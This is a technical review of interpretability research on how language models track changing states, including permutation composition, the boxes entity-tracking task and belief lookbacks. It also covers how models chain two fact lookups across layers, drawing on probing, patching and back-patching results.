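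| Algorithm | Probes | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each layer makes one more state readable | The stretch to restore grows by one token per layer |
| Parallel | All states become readable at the same layer | Restoring any stretch works before that layer and fails after it |
| Associative | Each layer doubles the length at which states are readable | The stretch to restore doubles with each layer |
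| Parity-associative | Parity is readable at all lengths after a few layers, and the full state as in the associative case | After those layers, restoring a long enough stretch recovers the rest of the state but leaves the parity wrong |

The associative pattern appears in patching because the effect of the first permutation moves along the sequence. By layer l, the last token depends on the first permutation only through a merged stretch, which may end as far as 2^l tokens from the start. Restoring fewer tokens misses that stretch.

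The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Probing and patching always gave the same classification for a given model. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model used the sequential algorithm. They also found no evidence of the parallel algorithm, even for three objects, where it would have worked.

Other evidence supports the grouping. The parity-associative models had early-layer heads that attended mostly to odd permutations. For three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, and for five objects at 84%. No head in the associative models exceeded 6%. In the middle layers of the parity-associative models for three objects, probes gave the right order a probability of about one third, as expected if the model has computed only the parity.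 In the associative models, attention formed a rough tree.

But Li and colleagues stress that these signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient". A model that runs the associative algorithm must produce the associative pattern, but another mechanism might produce it too. The attention trees contained redundant and crossing branches, and the scan in the parity-associative models seemed brittle, possibly relying on heuristics or memorised cases. The results are stronger evidence that the models don't simulate one state per layer than that they run a clean version of either algorithm.

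### What decides which algorithm a model learns

The order of the training data was sometimes enough to change which algorithm a model learned. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm when pretrained and the parity-associative one when they started from random weights.

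The two kinds of model already differed early in training. Associative models improved at parity and at the full state together, while parity-associative models learned parity for the whole sequence before learning the rest of the state. The associative models usually generalised better to longer sequences. Both kinds stayed accurate up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, but the parity-associative models still got the parity right at some lengths beyond the point where they stopped getting the full state right.

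Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on something else. Models first trained to predict only parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. After prior training on sequences with uneven, topic-like patterns of tokens, all the models learned the associative algorithm. Prior training on random tokens made no difference, so the structure of the topic-like sequences must have mattered. Starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them also had no obvious effect, and two of five models learned the associative algorithm.

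### Why five objects are the hard case

Rearranging three objects comes down to two counts. Every permutation is a rotation by r places, where r is 0, 1 or 2, possibly followed by a flip that swaps two objects. Each flip reverses the direction of the rotations after it. If f is 1 for permutations with a flip and 0 for the others, the total rotation is

$$R = \sum_i (-1)^{f_1 + \dots + f_{i-1}}\, r_i \pmod 3$$

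A network can count the flips before each position, use their parity to give each rotation a sign, and add up the signed rotations. Counting the flips and adding the rotations are both sums over the input, so the number of layers doesn't depend on the input's length.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found a trained transformer stacking counts in a similar way. Their task has three running numbers, X, Y and Z. One pair of inputs raises or lowers X by 1. Another pair raises or lowers Y by 1 and also adds the current X to Z or subtracts it. The order of the inputs therefore matters for Z, but Z is still a sum:

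$$Z_t = \sum_{i \le t} X_{i-1} v_i$$

Here v is 1 when input i raises Y, −1 when it lowers Y and 0 otherwise. Three four-layer models got all three numbers right about 98% of the time at positions 17 to 100. Zhang and Li then altered the activations at one position as if X were higher. The predicted Z rose if the input at that position raised Y, fell if it lowered Y, and changed much less if it only affected X. This suggests that the models compute X at every position and then add up the values they need.

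With five objects, counting can determine only the parity of the permutation, which leaves 60 possible orders. A scan must be able to merge the summaries of two neighbouring stretches into a summary of both. Zhang and Li show that such summaries correspond to quotients in group theory. The even permutations of five objects have only trivial quotients, so a summary that merges must contain either the entire permutation or nothing. Five is the smallest number of objects whose permutations can't be reduced to stacked counts.

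Reading the input in order requires remembering less. In a shell game with one ball, someone who watches all the shuffles only needs to remember where the ball is now. But if one person watches the first half and another watches the second, the second person doesn't know where the ball starts, so they have to record where it would end up from every possible starting place, which is the whole permutation.

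Permutations of five objects are also a useful test because many other problems can be rewritten as sequences of them. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this is true of every problem in NC1, the class that circuits of two-input gates can solve with logarithmic depth. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as researchers generally expect, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can compose these permutations at every length. In *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026), attention-based models needed more layers as sequences of even permutations grew, while the paper's own recurrent design needed only one or two. Twelve layers can still be enough for 100 permutations, because the associative algorithm needs only seven rounds.

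### Replications and longer sequences

Zhang and Li partly replicated the permutation experiments. They trained Pythia-160M on permutations of three objects, three times from random weights and once from the pretrained model. The pretrained run and two of the random-weight runs matched the associative algorithm, and the other run learned parity first, so both behaviours reappeared. Li and colleagues had found that Pythia models trained from random weights tended to learn the parity-associative algorithm, but four runs are too few to show how often each algorithm appears.

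Zhang and Li did not reproduce the five-object result in a different setup. They used narrower models with 4, 8 or 12 layers, and none of the 36 runs they report produced the associative algorithm. The models either learned parity first or made no progress. They also ran the original five-object code once, and the model performed no better than chance. However, that run used 16-bit arithmetic, which Li and colleagues had used only for models above 700 million parameters, and Zhang and Li exclude the run from their analysis. Whether a model learns the associative algorithm for five objects may therefore depend heavily on how it is trained.

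Zhang and Li also measured the sequence length up to which models of different depths stayed accurate on three objects after 10,000 training steps. The median length was 6.5 tokens with 3 layers, 9 with 4, 15 with 7 and 39 with 12. Each doubling of the length therefore took about three and a half extra layers, compared with one in the ideal algorithm and about five in the models that Merrill and Sabharwal trained.

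Once the models lost track of the exact state, their accuracy settled at about 1 in 3 for permutations of three objects, 1 in 12 for four and 1 in 60 for five, which is what a model would get by computing the permutation's parity and guessing among the permutations that share it. For even permutations of five objects, where parity doesn't help, accuracy was at chance. In 28 models trained on seven other groups of updates, including permutations of four objects, shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed the predictions past the point where the models lost the exact state. More training didn't necessarily help. After five million training updates, one model for four objects could track the state exactly for only nine tokens.

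All six recurrent networks that Zhang and Li analysed got further, reaching near-exact tracking of even permutations of five objects, although one later lost it. Each first went through a stage of tracking where two of the objects were, which narrowed the 60 possible orders to three. Like the shell-game summary, this kind of summary can be updated in order but not merged. Zhang and Li found no such stage in standard transformers.

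Building the scan into the architecture helps with longer inputs. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) trained models on sequences of 4 to 18 permutations of five objects and tested them on sequences of up to 180. GPT-2 did slightly worse than Mamba, which has a simple form of recurrence, while a transformer designed around an explicit scan made few errors even on sequences far longer than those it was trained on. Writing out the steps can still leave models generalising poorly to longer inputs, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) found for the full set of permutations.

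*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates easy kinds of updates from hard ones. Its programs write to each variable only once, overwrite variables, increment them with wraparound, or mix overwriting with swaps between variables. Models with 275 million parameters were trained on 8 to 256 updates. Transformers learned the write-once and overwriting programs at those lengths but became less accurate on longer ones, immediately with one position encoding and at about ten times the training length with another. They never fully learned the programs with swaps. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, was perfectly accurate on all the programs except those with swaps, on up to 64,000 updates.

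The same paper tested language models without training them on the task, which is closer to how people use them. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models did well on write-once programs and reached about 90% on overwriting, but did no better than chance on swaps at any length. So pretrained models may not already be able to apply the scans that Li and colleagues found after fine-tuning. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well on write-once and overwriting programs but fell to chance on increments and swaps between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Those are reasoning models answering in free text, so their scores don't isolate what a single forward pass can do.

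*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) points out that permutations rearrange a fixed set of slots, whereas stories and programs keep introducing new people, objects and variables, so their state can grow with the text.

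## Gathering the relevant facts only when the question is asked

A model that tracks permutations has to combine updates. Ordinary text is often more like the overwritten variable, where only the latest change matters. If a story says Anna moved the key to the drawer, and the key doesn't come up again, that one sentence gives its location. A model could read the whole story without working out where anything is, then find the relevant sentence when someone asks about the key. It could also update a record of every object as it reads, like a recurrent network. The best evidence so far suggests that pretrained transformers mostly gather the facts when the question is asked.

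### The dispute over probed entity states

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early argument for a running record in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They studied BART and T5, which have encoders, so the vector at a word can also reflect later text. In one of their datasets, Alchemy, each text lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. They fine-tuned the models on these texts, then trained a linear probe on the vectors at the words that first describe each beaker. The probe predicted the beaker's final contents correctly about 75% of the time. On a second dataset, from text adventure games, their probes predicted the complete state correctly for 95 to 97% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 82% for always guessing the most common state.

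They also edited the vectors. One text ended with an instruction to drain the first beaker, and another with an instruction to drain the second. Copying the second beaker's vectors from the second text into the first should make both beakers count as empty for the rest of the model. T5 then wrote instructions consistent with two empty beakers 75% of the time, up from 38%.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, objected that most of the Alchemy cases were trivial. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beaker states were the same as at the start. Many others were empty, which a probe can predict from the word "drain" without any information about what the beaker held. These trivial cases made up 87.6% of the data. The probe got 86.8% of them right, but only 3.1% of the rest.

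This makes the Alchemy probing result weak evidence that the models track states. The editing experiment is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the models use something stored at the beaker's description. But it also relied on draining, so the stored information may only mark the beaker as empty. Kim and Schuster conclude only that these tests don't show that the models can track states, not that the models can't.

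Most current language models have no encoder, so the vectors at a beaker's first description can't reflect instructions that come later. The model would have to store a running record at later tokens.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster designed a task without these shortcuts. A text gives the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one between boxes. Each box holds at most three objects, from a list of 100 everyday nouns. The text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 2 contains", and the model has to list everything in that box. No operation empties a box, so no single word reveals the answer. Of the models tested without fine-tuning, only the GPT-3.5 models, which were trained on code as well as text, could track boxes whose contents changed.

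Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used the task to study the inside of CodeLlama-13B, and repeated parts of the analysis on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B. A short text in their format looks like this:

> The key is in Box 0, the book is in Box 1, the cup is in Box 2. Put the ring into Box 1. Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

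The correct answer is the book, the ring and the key. The model might update the contents of every box as it reads, or it might collect information about Box 1 only when the question is asked. To compare these hypotheses, Tang and colleagues trained two sets of probes on the vector at the final "the". One set predicted each object's location from eight options, the seven boxes and "not present". The other predicted only whether each object was in the box in question.

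On objects that the text mentioned, the probes for all boxes stayed below 30% accuracy in CodeLlama (chance is about 12%). The probes for the queried box reached nearly 90% (chance is about 50%). A third set of probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the final vector contained information about the whole text, but not sorted by box.

The 90% figure overstates how well the probes worked, because most objects are not in the queried box. The probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their placements there were correct. These results were still far better than those at the box number in the question, just before "contains the", where the corresponding figures were 36% and 9%.

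The final token could lack a record of all the boxes because the record is elsewhere, so Tang and colleagues also probed the box numbers inside each operation for what that box contained so far. These probes found 29% of the objects in CodeLlama and 51% in Llama, but when they placed an object in a box, they were right only 13% and 15% of the time. So the models seem to assemble a box's contents only at the very end of the question.

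Once the question is asked, the model could still apply the operations one at a time, with each layer starting from the contents a lower layer had worked out. If so, the contents before the last operation should become readable in earlier layers than the final contents. Tang and colleagues trained probes for each earlier state and found no such order in texts whose questions the models had answered correctly. The earlier states were readable at around the same layers as the final one, but less accurately, which is what we'd expect if the probes were picking up the objects the states have in common.

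This alone wouldn't rule out the merging algorithm that Li, Guo and Andreas found in models trained on permutations, because that algorithm doesn't compute the earlier states at the last token either. But the algorithm also leaves a running state at every position, and probing the operations showed little sign of one.

A bigger worry is that CodeLlama is bad at the task. When the queried box wasn't empty, it listed the full contents correctly only 12.6% of the time after one operation on that box, and 2.4% after seven. Llama scored 29% and 26%, which rose to 91% and 57% with two worked examples in the prompt. Tang and colleagues ran their probes for the final contents without the worked examples. A model that does the task well might use a different method, and they found that examples in the prompt changed some of CodeLlama's internal behaviour.

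### Lookbacks

Even when the boxes' contents don't change, finding the right object takes several steps. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a version of the boxes task without operations. They found that 72 attention heads in Llama-7B were enough to match the full model's accuracy of 66%, even with the output of every other head replaced by its average. These heads carry the object's position, rather than its name, from the box label to the end of the text. The last group of heads then uses that position to find the object's token and copy it.

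In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced a similar process through the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model reads a story in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills one with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model then has to answer what one of them believes a container holds.

Prakash and colleagues call the model's method a lookback. The model makes two copies of some identifying information. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token, together with the payload, which is content the model may need later. It puts the other copy, the pointer, at the token that needs the payload. The later token's query contains the pointer and the earlier token's key contains the address, so an attention head can match the two and copy the payload to the later token.

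The model identifies each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, so Bob is the first character and Carla the second. To answer a question about Carla and her container, the model uses two lookbacks. The first looks for the drink that goes with the second character and the second container, but retrieves only the fact that it is the second drink. The second lookback uses that position as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

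Prakash and colleagues confirmed this by patching. They replaced the vector at the final token with one from another story, in which Carla came first and the correct answer was tea. If the vector already contained the answer, the model should have switched from coffee to tea. When they patched any layer from 34 to 52, it answered beer, which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original one. The patch produced tea only after layer 56. So the vector at the final token holds the drink's position in the story for about 20 layers before it holds the word for the drink.

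The labels are in place earlier. Information about order appears at the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34, and at the drinks, which link all three, in layers 33 to 38. These results come from 80 stories for which the model answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn lookbacks because they process text without knowing what questions will follow. Labelling facts so that they are easy to find is more practical than working out the answer to every possible question. The model still stores in advance which character, container and drink belong together, but it doesn't fetch the drink until the question supplies the pointer.

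The same seems to hold when a story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, which changes what Bob knows. Up to layer 23, patching the sentence about who can see whom was enough to change the answer, and after layer 31, patching the question and answer tokens was enough. Between those layers, changing the answer required patching both together, as we'd expect if the later tokens were using a pointer to look back at that sentence. The model seems to retrieve what Bob saw when it processes the question, without first rewriting its record of the story.

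### Adding an object

Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles an added object in much the same way as one that was there from the start. Four groups of heads do most of the work:

1. In early layers, heads at the box number in the description or the "put" sentence read that phrase and record the object's position.
2. In the middle layers, heads at the box number in the question attend to the earlier mention of the same number and copy the position.
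3. Also in the middle layers, heads at the final token fetch the position from the box number in the question.
4. In later layers, heads at the final token use the position to attend to the object itself, and raise the score for its name.

The circuits for described and added objects share many heads in the last two steps but few in the first two. Even so, the heads that record the position do a similar job in both, since each circuit still worked fairly well with the other's position heads.

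Tang and colleagues then replaced the final token's middle-layer vector with one from a text that had the phrases in a different order and entirely different objects. The model named the objects at the corresponding positions in the original text, both the described one and the added one. The same directions in the vector encoded both positions.

The model can do without a running record because the ring goes into Box 1 whether or not the book is already there. It can look up the book and the ring separately, without working out what the box held before the ring was added. However, it often fails to combine the two. On texts with one added object, CodeLlama's first word was correct 91% of the time but its full list only 19%, because it usually named either the described objects or the added one, but not both.

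### Removing an object

Removal is harder to study because a correct answer leaves out the removed object. Standard patching methods trace what makes a model produce a word, so they don't show what keeps it from mentioning that object.

Tang and colleagues first compared each object's score with and without a sentence that removes an object. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, possibly because it made clear that the answer would be one of them. The removed object's score rose less, so it fell behind the others. The same thing happened, more weakly, when the sentence removed the object from a box that the question didn't ask about. Most of the other models they tested showed this pattern too, including some with no pretraining on code.

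To find where the model records a removal, Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each object-box pair as absent, present or removed. The probes detected the removal at both the object's name and the box number in the "remove" sentence, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. The researchers then erased the directions the probes used, one layer at a time, and had the model answer again. Erasing them at the object's name in an early layer brought the object back into the answer, but erasing them at the box number did not do so at any layer.

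The model has information about which object left which box, but it uses a tag on the object alone. This tag is a stored result that covers only its own sentence. Probes for a running list of removals across sentences performed almost at chance.

In the boxes data, a removal tag that doesn't specify the box usually works, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. It's less clear how the model handles a move. Tang and colleagues describe a move as a removal tag on the object plus a link to its new box, but if that tag fully suppressed the object, it would do so in the new box too. So the suppression must be partial, or something must outweigh it. They found signs of a second mechanism that takes the box into account, but it appears to be weak. They couldn't trace the full path from the tag to the answer.

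### Predicting and repairing failures

A tag that does not depend on the box should cause mistakes in situations that the original task never includes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations and counted how often the models wrongly left out the object. In the failed texts, they erased the tag at a single layer to see whether the object returned to the model's answer. The repair figures are for whichever layer worked best.

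| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: object missing | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: object missing | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

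The example with two pills is the clearest test, because nothing in the text suggests that the pill in Box 3 was removed. CodeLlama still left it out more than half the time, and erasing the tag usually restored it. The hat example is more debatable, since a reader might assume that the writer got the box number wrong.

Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama much less with the peach. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to put the two operations in the right order, which erasing a tag can't fix. Llama almost never made this mistake, so its 50% repair rate comes from only a handful of texts. Llama must have some way of giving the later operation priority, which a tag on the object alone doesn't explain.

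### Why permutations lead to a different method

Tang and colleagues suspect that their results differ from those of Li, Guo and Andreas because the two tasks refer to objects differently. In the boxes texts, the words of the answer appear in the input, and every operation names the object it affects. A model has less need to work out intermediate states, because the last sentence that mentions an object is enough to determine where it is. In the permutation task, each permutation refers only to places, and which object is in a given place depends on all the earlier permutations.

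Training probably also matters. The permutation models were rewarded for computing each state along the way, whereas predicting general text rarely requires knowing the contents of every box after every sentence.

Kim and Schuster created a variant of the boxes task that could help distinguish between these explanations. It includes an operation that moves the contents of one box to another without listing them, so a model has to know what the first box held. Tang and colleagues used only operations that name their objects, so their results don't show whether pretrained models would compute intermediate contents when they need them or get the answer wrong.

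### Entity tracking in small models

Much smaller models can do well on more natural texts. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between places such as a drawer and a basket. It tests whether a model gives a higher probability to a continuation with an object in the right place than to one with it in the wrong place. The accuracy of the Pythia models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above guessing, to 89.6% at 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter model matched the human participants, who averaged 79.3% when choosing between two answers.

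Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect even on the most complicated stories, while people did worse as the number of objects and moves grew. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people had at most 40 seconds to read a story before answering, whereas a model can attend to every word of the text when it answers.

The models did about as well when made-up words or unlikely things, such as a volcano, replaced the usual objects, so they probably weren't guessing from which objects usually go in which places. But this doesn't show that they keep a running record, because the question is always where an object is, and nearly every move names both the object and its destination. Finding the last move that involves the object would be enough to answer. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that tests of a model's output can't identify its algorithm, and they leave open whether the circuits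 found in the boxes task also operate on stories like these.

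## Chaining fact lookups across layers

In the boxes task, the text contains every fact the model needs. Many other questions require the model to look up facts it learned in training, in the right order. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Completing it takes two fact lookups, or hops. The first identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder, and the second gives his mother's name, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts. The model has to retrieve his name from its weights before it can look up anything about him.

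### Two lookups in one pass

In the simplest version, the first lookup happens at the end of the song's title. Attention brings in the words "singer of" from earlier in the prompt, and MLPs in the early layers add information about Stevie Wonder to the vector there. Attention then copies this information to the last token of the prompt, where MLPs in later layers combine it with "mother" and add Lula.

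Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to find this order in six models of 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They took a vector from the model while it was processing a question and inserted it into a second prompt, which briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder. The model then continued the text by describing whatever the vector represented. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity first became readable at the end of the title around layer 8, and the answer at the last token around layer 17. These averages cover only correctly answered questions for which Patchscopes recovered the name. It recovered the bridge entity in 49% of cases and the answer in 71%. Where it did not recover the bridge entity, either the technique missed it or the model answered without it.

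Biran and colleagues also checked which components produce the answer at the last token. In all six models, MLP outputs made the predicted word the top guess more often than attention outputs did, as we'd expect from a lookup. But attention outputs also did so in 10 to 29% of correctly answered questions, so the models may retrieve the second fact in more than one way.

### Why later layers need their own copy of a fact

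Each layer has its own weights and runs only once per forward pass. Suppose the MLP in layer 6 stores the name of Stevie Wonder's mother. That is enough to complete "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", because his name is in the text. In the two-hop prompt, his identity may not be available until layer 8, after layer 6 has run. The model then needs the same fact stored in a higher layer.

Storing every fact in the higher layers wouldn't solve the problem. To answer where Stevie Wonder's mother was born, the model has to identify her as Lula early enough to leave layers for looking up her birthplace. To answer both questions, the model needs the fact about his mother stored at two depths.

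Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed what happens when nothing in training encourages a model to make the second copy. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 random facts. The training data included every fact on its own, plus some of the two-hop combinations formed from 95% of the facts. The other 5% never appeared in a combination.

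After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but had reached at most 9.2% accuracy on new combinations of the first group of facts. With around 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. This delayed success is called grokking. The model never succeeded on combinations of the other facts, even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to find out what had changed during grokking. Their inputs have three tokens, which in ordinary words might be "Barack", "wife" and "born in". After grokking, the first five layers retrieve Michelle, the bridge entity, at the second token and keep the relation "born in" available at the third. The top three layers combine the two and retrieve 1964. Michelle was already readable at layer 5 before grokking, but patching the vector there had little effect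 on the answer. The model barely used the bridge entity at that stage, presumably because it had memorised the answers to the training questions.

The model eventually switches because the two-lookup method needs less storage. In one setting, training included 7.2 two-hop combinations for every fact in the first group. Memorising everything would require storing about 314,000 items, while the two-lookup method stores two copies of all 40,000 facts, or 80,000 items. Penalising large weights during training favours the two-lookup method, and Wang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty sped up the switch. A higher ratio of combinations to single facts also sped it up, but adding more data at the same ratio did not.

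The same reasoning explains the failure on the other 5% of facts. If a fact never comes second in training, nothing pushes the model to store it in the upper layers, so it isn't available there when a question needs it. The model did generalise to new facts when comparing two entities. A comparison also needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so both can use the same layers. Reusing layers would let a single copy of each fact serve both hops, which is one reason researchers are interested in looped transformers.

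### Changing Texas to California

Small models trained on invented facts may work differently from a language model trained on ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, demonstrated the two-step route in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The researchers identified features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin".

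They then replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this change shouldn't have produced "Sacramento". Merin's patching experiment on cities and capitals, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

However, the intervention doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that Lindsey and colleagues found shortcut circuits in the model alongside real two-hop circuits. A direct association between Dallas and Austin can contribute to the same answer, and a strong enough change to the state can override that association.

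### The weaker second hop in 2024

Yang and colleagues had earlier tried to measure how often each hop occurs, using 45,595 two-hop prompts and LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To test for the first hop, they changed the song in a prompt, such as from "Thriller" to "Superstition", and checked whether the model's internal score for "Stevie" rose at the end of the title. At the best layer, it rose in 71%, 72% and 78% of prompts for the three model sizes, compared with 50% by chance.

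To test the second hop, they nudged the vector x at the end of the title in the direction that most increases this score:

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha \nabla_x \mathrm{Recall}(x)$$

Here α is the size of the nudge, and Recall(x) is the log probability of "Stevie" when the model's final output step is applied to x. If the model uses the bridge entity, the nudge should bring its predictions closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so in 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts, where chance is again 50%. Larger models were therefore better at recalling the bridge entity but no better at using it. Wang and colleagues suggest that missing copies of facts in the upper layers could explain this.

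The averages combine types of question with very different results. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a certain national anthem, the nudge worked in 82 to 89% of cases. The test measures only the direction of a very small change at one layer, so the percentages don't measure how often the models answered correctly. Yang and colleagues note that a model could use other layers or routes, which would make their figures underestimates.

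### Back-patching

For each model, Biran and colleagues collected questions that it got wrong even though it could answer both hops separately. The bridge entity was still readable at the end of the title in 41 to 78% of these cases, so the first lookup had often succeeded. They suspected that it had happened too late, after the layers that could have used its result.

The timing gives this only modest support. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average in the failures and at layer 8.9 in the successes. But in LLaMA 2 7B the difference was 0.2 layers, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

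Biran and colleagues tested this more directly with back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. A bridge entity that was resolved too late can then reach the layers that store facts about it. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one such patch produced the right answer.

This suggests that many failures come from where a result appears in the network, since the patch adds no new knowledge. But a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs. The 66% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the expected rate for one pair chosen in advance. Back-patching also sends the vector through some layers twice, so the extra processing could help, although that processing doesn't seem to explain the similar gain that Lepori and colleagues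 found for "bank".

### How tests exclude memorised pairs

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without performing either hop. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the model is meant to look up her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host, the United States. But it might answer "the United States" because it associates the country with Johansson, or guess it because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

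Biran and colleagues tested whether the model could guess each answer from only part of the question, and discarded the questions where it could. For example, they discarded the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" if the model answered Yoko Ono to either "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". The model could still have memorised the answer to a whole question.

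Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, went further in excluding shortcuts with a dataset called SOCRATES. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and dropped any question whose starting entity and answer appeared together in a document, under any of their names. They also dropped questions where the starting entity's name gives away the bridge, as "University of Washington" does for the United States.

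For each model, the evaluation excluded questions the model could answer without the starting entity, as well as responses that wrote out the intermediate step. The score is the share of remaining questions the model answers correctly, among those for which it knows both single facts. Scores were about three times as high on a comparison set with a similar mix of questions but without these precautions.

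GPT-4o scored 7.6% on SOCRATES overall, mostly because the bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions. It got 5.7% of those right, compared with 84.5% when the bridge was a country. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed nearly the same split. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text more often mentions facts about countries together or combines them. That would fit Wang and colleagues' explanation, since a model gains from storing a fact in its upper layers only if the fact is sometimes needed for the second lookup. These results are for models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones.

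The training data of commercial models isn't public, so the document search can't rule out every memorised pair. OLMo 7B provides a cleaner check because researchers can inspect all its pretraining data. Of the 110 questions for which it could recall both facts at some point and probably wasn't guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point. In 12 of those, it learned the single facts before the combination, and the starting entity and the answer never appeared together in its pretraining data. So even a fairly small model can chain facts after ordinary pretraining, though it rarely does.

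### Facts learned separately and together

Another way to rule out memorised answers is to train a model on invented facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these two-fact chains, the training data also included the two-hop question about the spouse's birthplace, both with and without written steps. For another 243, it included only the two facts, each in its own document.

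The models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them by writing out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy on the 243 held-out chains was at chance. Even the probability of the right city was no higher than that of a random city from the test set in the two models where Balesni and colleagues could measure it.

This looks very similar to the failure Wang and colleagues found, because the held-out facts had only ever appeared on their own. Balesni and colleagues tested whether the missing copy in the later layers was the whole problem by putting the facts in the right layers of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then trained the whole model on the two-hop questions. Accuracy did not improve. Rewarding the model for representing Hay at layer 10 also failed, because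 it learned to represent the bridge entities from the training questions but not new ones.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the representation of Hay may have the wrong form. The model learns to produce Hay as an output when it learns that Russ is married to her, but it learns her birthplace with Hay as an input. A vector that makes the model write "Hay" may therefore not trigger the facts it has learned about her. Writing out the steps avoids the problem by turning the output into a token that the model can take as input.

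Another possible reason, which Balesni and colleagues acknowledge, is that their training data had too few two-hop questions per fact to make the models learn the method, wherever the facts were stored. The data had one two-hop question for every two facts in a demonstrated chain, while Wang and colleagues got their results with many more combinations than facts.

In other conditions, the models could combine facts at once:

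- When both facts about a chain always appeared in the same training document, accuracy rose above zero. This could partly be because the model learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, so it is weaker evidence of two lookups.
- When the facts were in the prompt, mixed with ten irrelevant chains, Llama 3 8B could also combine them, but here it could read both facts with attention rather than looking them up in its weights.
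- When only the first fact was invented and the second came from pretraining, accuracy averaged about 20%. For example, the model learned that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name its creator.

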